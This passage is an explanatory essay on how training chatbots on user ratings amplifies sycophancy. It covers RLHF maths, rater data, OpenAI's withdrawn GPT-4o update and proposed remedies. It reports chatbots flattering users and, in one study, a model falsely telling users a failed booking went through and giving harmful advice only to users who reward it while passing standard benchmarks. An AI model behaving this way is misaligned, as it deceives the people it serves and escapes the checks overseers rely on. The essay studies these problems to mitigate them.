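Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance ranking for job, housing and credit adverts. This would remove the effect of relevance predictions but not of prices. A platform could also collect the missing measure by showing a small share of these adverts to randomly chosen eligible users and asking whether they were glad to see them. The answers would cover people the auction normally leaves out, but someone would have to pay for views that the platform would otherwise have sold to a higher bidder.

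## Do user ratings bias chatbots in the same way?

An advertising platform would have to pay to find out whether people were glad to see a job advert, but chatbot developers routinely collect such judgements. Paid raters compare answers, users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers train the chatbot to write answers that are rated highly. A rating is closer to a stated preference than a click on an advert is. But people usually rate an answer moments after reading it, before they know whether the advice was any good.

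### From pairs of answers to a trained chatbot

Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. It writes two answers to the same question, A and B, and a rater picks one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a number r, its reward, so that

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

fits the raters' choices as well as possible. The developers then adjust the chatbot to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this method, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If training works perfectly, the result is

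new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/c)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and c is the penalty coefficient.

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. With c = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. The table shows the effect on a chatbot that chooses between the two answers, for this preference and for a much weaker one.

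| Agreeable answer before training | After, if raters pick it 60% of the time | After, if raters pick it 52.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 73% |
| 10% | 87% | 23% |
| 1% | 37% | 3% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the chatbot. The size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty coefficient. With c = 1, the odds in the 60% case would rise by only half. Real training also follows the formula only approximately, because reward models learn from limited data and the chatbot never quite reaches the optimum.

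### Do raters prefer agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), looked for this preference in three public collections of human choices. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The last column below leaves out pairs in which both answers agreed with the user equally.

| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Winning share of the more agreeable answer |
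|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

The study calls this preference weak and finds it largely where agreement is appropriate, as when the user has a fact right. That describes the raters fairly, but 59% is almost the figure in the example above, so a weak preference can still do harm once training has amplified it. However, the answers differed in other ways too, and some of the agreeable ones may have won because they were better.

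Cases where the user is wrong are more telling. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment the agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions may share the misconception in the question, and so reward agreement more than an independent rater would. That would fit this pattern, but the three collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the contrast doesn't show whether the conjecture is right.

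Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got the higher average reward. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the question.

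### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. The chatbots nevertheless endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. (The paper's headline figure, that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than people do, seems to be an average of differences in percentage points, because on the Reddit posts the human rate is zero.)

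The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight rounds, those with the flattering chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Making the tone friendlier or more neutral did not change the effects on judgement, and in another experiment, telling people that the advice came from a human did not change them either.

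These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot lowering people's confidence, although Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was right, so some participants may have been justified in feeling surer. In the other two experiments, which used conflicts from the Reddit forum, the endorsement went against the forum's verdict, and the effects on judgement were larger.

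The finding about ratings matters more when choosing a target. If people rate flattering advice higher and plan to come back for more, training a chatbot on ratings or return visits will make it flatter users more.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

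OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, much as X adds up weighted predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how memory worked, and used fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked good on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If a thumbs-up signal has enough weight, it can rank a flattering answer above a frank one, just as the higher reply weight raised the insult's rank in the earlier example.

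OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Standard evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, but no evaluation that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The metrics for such tests included thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering chatbot could do well on all of them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

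Afterwards, OpenAI began adding measures of sycophancy to its launch tests and said that behavioural problems could block a launch even if A/B results were good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is likely a better proxy, though participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also expected to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

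OpenAI's account is candid, but it isn't experimental evidence. The company withdrew all the changes together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Training for ratings, sales and votes

Experiments on smaller models isolate the effect of the target better. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

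Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users rated error messages badly and could not see the failure. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed similar problems.

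The team had designed some of these users to reward bad advice, which makes the result less surprising. They therefore ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot learned to identify those users from hints about their character and gave bad advice only to them. The target favours this behaviour because, among 1,000 users, giving everyone bad advice would lose the approval of 980, whereas giving it only to the 20 who reward it gains their approval without losing anyone else's. Tests on typical users would miss the problem, and the standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

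In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced ratings with success in a market. Two small models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in the variant shown here, also on the readers' stated reasons. Another model checked the texts for false or misleading claims.

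| Target | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Votes | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Votes | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Engagement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Engagement | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of these six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The rate for Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but this meant only about three more misleading posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate and won more engagement, so the trade-off between accuracy and engagement isn't inevitable. Misleading claims in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40% with almost no gain in sales, which suggests that some of the damage may come from the retraining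 itself. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen texts would help to separate the effect of retraining from that of the optimisation target.

The paper's abstract also exaggerates how closely the gains and harms go together. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The simulated readers seem to resemble real ones in one respect. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56% of 925 comparisons.

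### Writing answers instead of selecting posts

Feeds and chatbots have the same basic problem. Both maximise quick reactions in place of something developers can't measure directly. In both, staff choose the weights and then judge the result partly by the same reactions.

But a feed can only choose from posts that people have written, and those people take time to learn what the ranking promotes. A chatbot writes its own content, so training can raise how often it gives a particular answer from 1% to 37% of the time. A user who scrolls past a misleading post may also find one further down that contradicts it, while a chatbot usually gives a single answer.

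The direction of the bias also differs, because in-group bias in a feed favours some people's posts over others', while a sycophantic chatbot leans towards whoever is asking. Suppose Nadia tells it that party A's tax cut raised revenue, Tom tells it that the same cut lowered revenue, and it agrees with both. A count of its answers by party would show no lean, but it has misled either Nadia or Tom. To detect this, a tester has to ask the same question with different opinions attached.

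The source of the ratings also matters more for chatbots than for feeds. A feed learns from the person it serves, but a chatbot trained on paid raters' choices usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only the kinds of flattery that work on most people. Williams and colleagues point out that training on users' own ratings removes this protection, because the conversation contains information about the rater.

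Chatbot developers do have one advantage. Many questions have correct answers, so accuracy is available as a target.

### How well do the remedies work?

The easiest remedy is to change what raters are told to look for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this with a language model as the rater. They picked 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the rater reward agreement. For each value they wrote one set of instructions that emphasised it and one that favoured its opposite, then trained a small Llama model on each set. Some instructions that emphasised a value turned out to encourage sycophancy openly. The instructions for social harmony, for example, were to reward avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

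After training, the models agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages under instructions that emphasised these values, 37.9% under neutral instructions and 36.9% under instructions that worked against them. Working against the values therefore reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one percentage point compared with neutral instructions. The differences were still growing when training stopped, and the raters' choices in Community Alignment suggest that a different pool of people and questions could matter more than the wording of the instructions.

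Rewarding accuracy is straightforward in fields such as programming, where software can check the answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a reward for questions without an answer key. The model answers a question many times and predicts what its other answers will be. An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than predicted. In theory, with enough answers, sycophantic answers get a lower reward than honest ones. On one dataset, a measure of sycophancy fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user had stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. However, rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well, for reasons the paper doesn't establish. The method would also preserve any false beliefs the model has, and the tests did not cover the model's general abilities.

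Another option is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from simulated customers' ratings right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a language model had simulated the outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the required resolution. 200 people then shopped with one version or the other.

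| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two versions were almost equally popular at first, so the remedy barely reduced immediate satisfaction. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have given no reason to prefer the better one. The customer's later judgement is the chatbot version of the reflective self's judgement in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, with the advantage that the customer has since learned something new.

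A purchase has a clear outcome that is easy to simulate, but advice about a marriage does not, so a simulation of it would depend heavily on the language model's assumptions. Training on later ratings also reduced sycophancy in general only slightly. On a separate benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on later ratings 0.667.

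Finally, a developer can keep the reward and subtract a penalty for flattery, as a feed can subtract one for hostility. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the two-answer example, it is 0.41, equal to the reward gap, and it keeps the agreeable answer as common as it was before training. They haven't tested this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Someone also has to know when users are wrong, because a penalty applied when they are right would teach the chatbot to contradict them.

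Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a way to avoid this. They turned the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave into 329 separately scored criteria, and used a weighted sum of 89 of them as the reward. To score sycophancy without anyone needing to know the correct answer, a grader compares the chatbot's answer with a new one given with the user's opinion removed from the question. If the substance differs, the opinion probably caused the difference.

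The weights initially came from language models' rankings of answers, guided by the same document. The resulting reward still contained an incentive for sycophancy, so replacing human raters doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could find the incentive and turn it into a penalty. They report that this made three models substantially less influenced by users' opinions, including on topics left out of the training. Other weights involved a trade-off, as increasing the reward for fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful.

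### Agreement in recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 widely used models on 3,298 messages written to invite inappropriate agreement. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, which newer versions have since replaced. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, but they show that some developers have kept sycophancy very low on this test. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who seemed open to it.

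Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the models' average rate of sycophancy by 7 points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else had little effect. Many chatbots now store such information to personalise their answers, so a model that passes a sycophancy test with no profile may do worse with a regular user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that chatbots may need to leave the profile out when a question calls for correction. The system would first have to detect that the user might be wrong.
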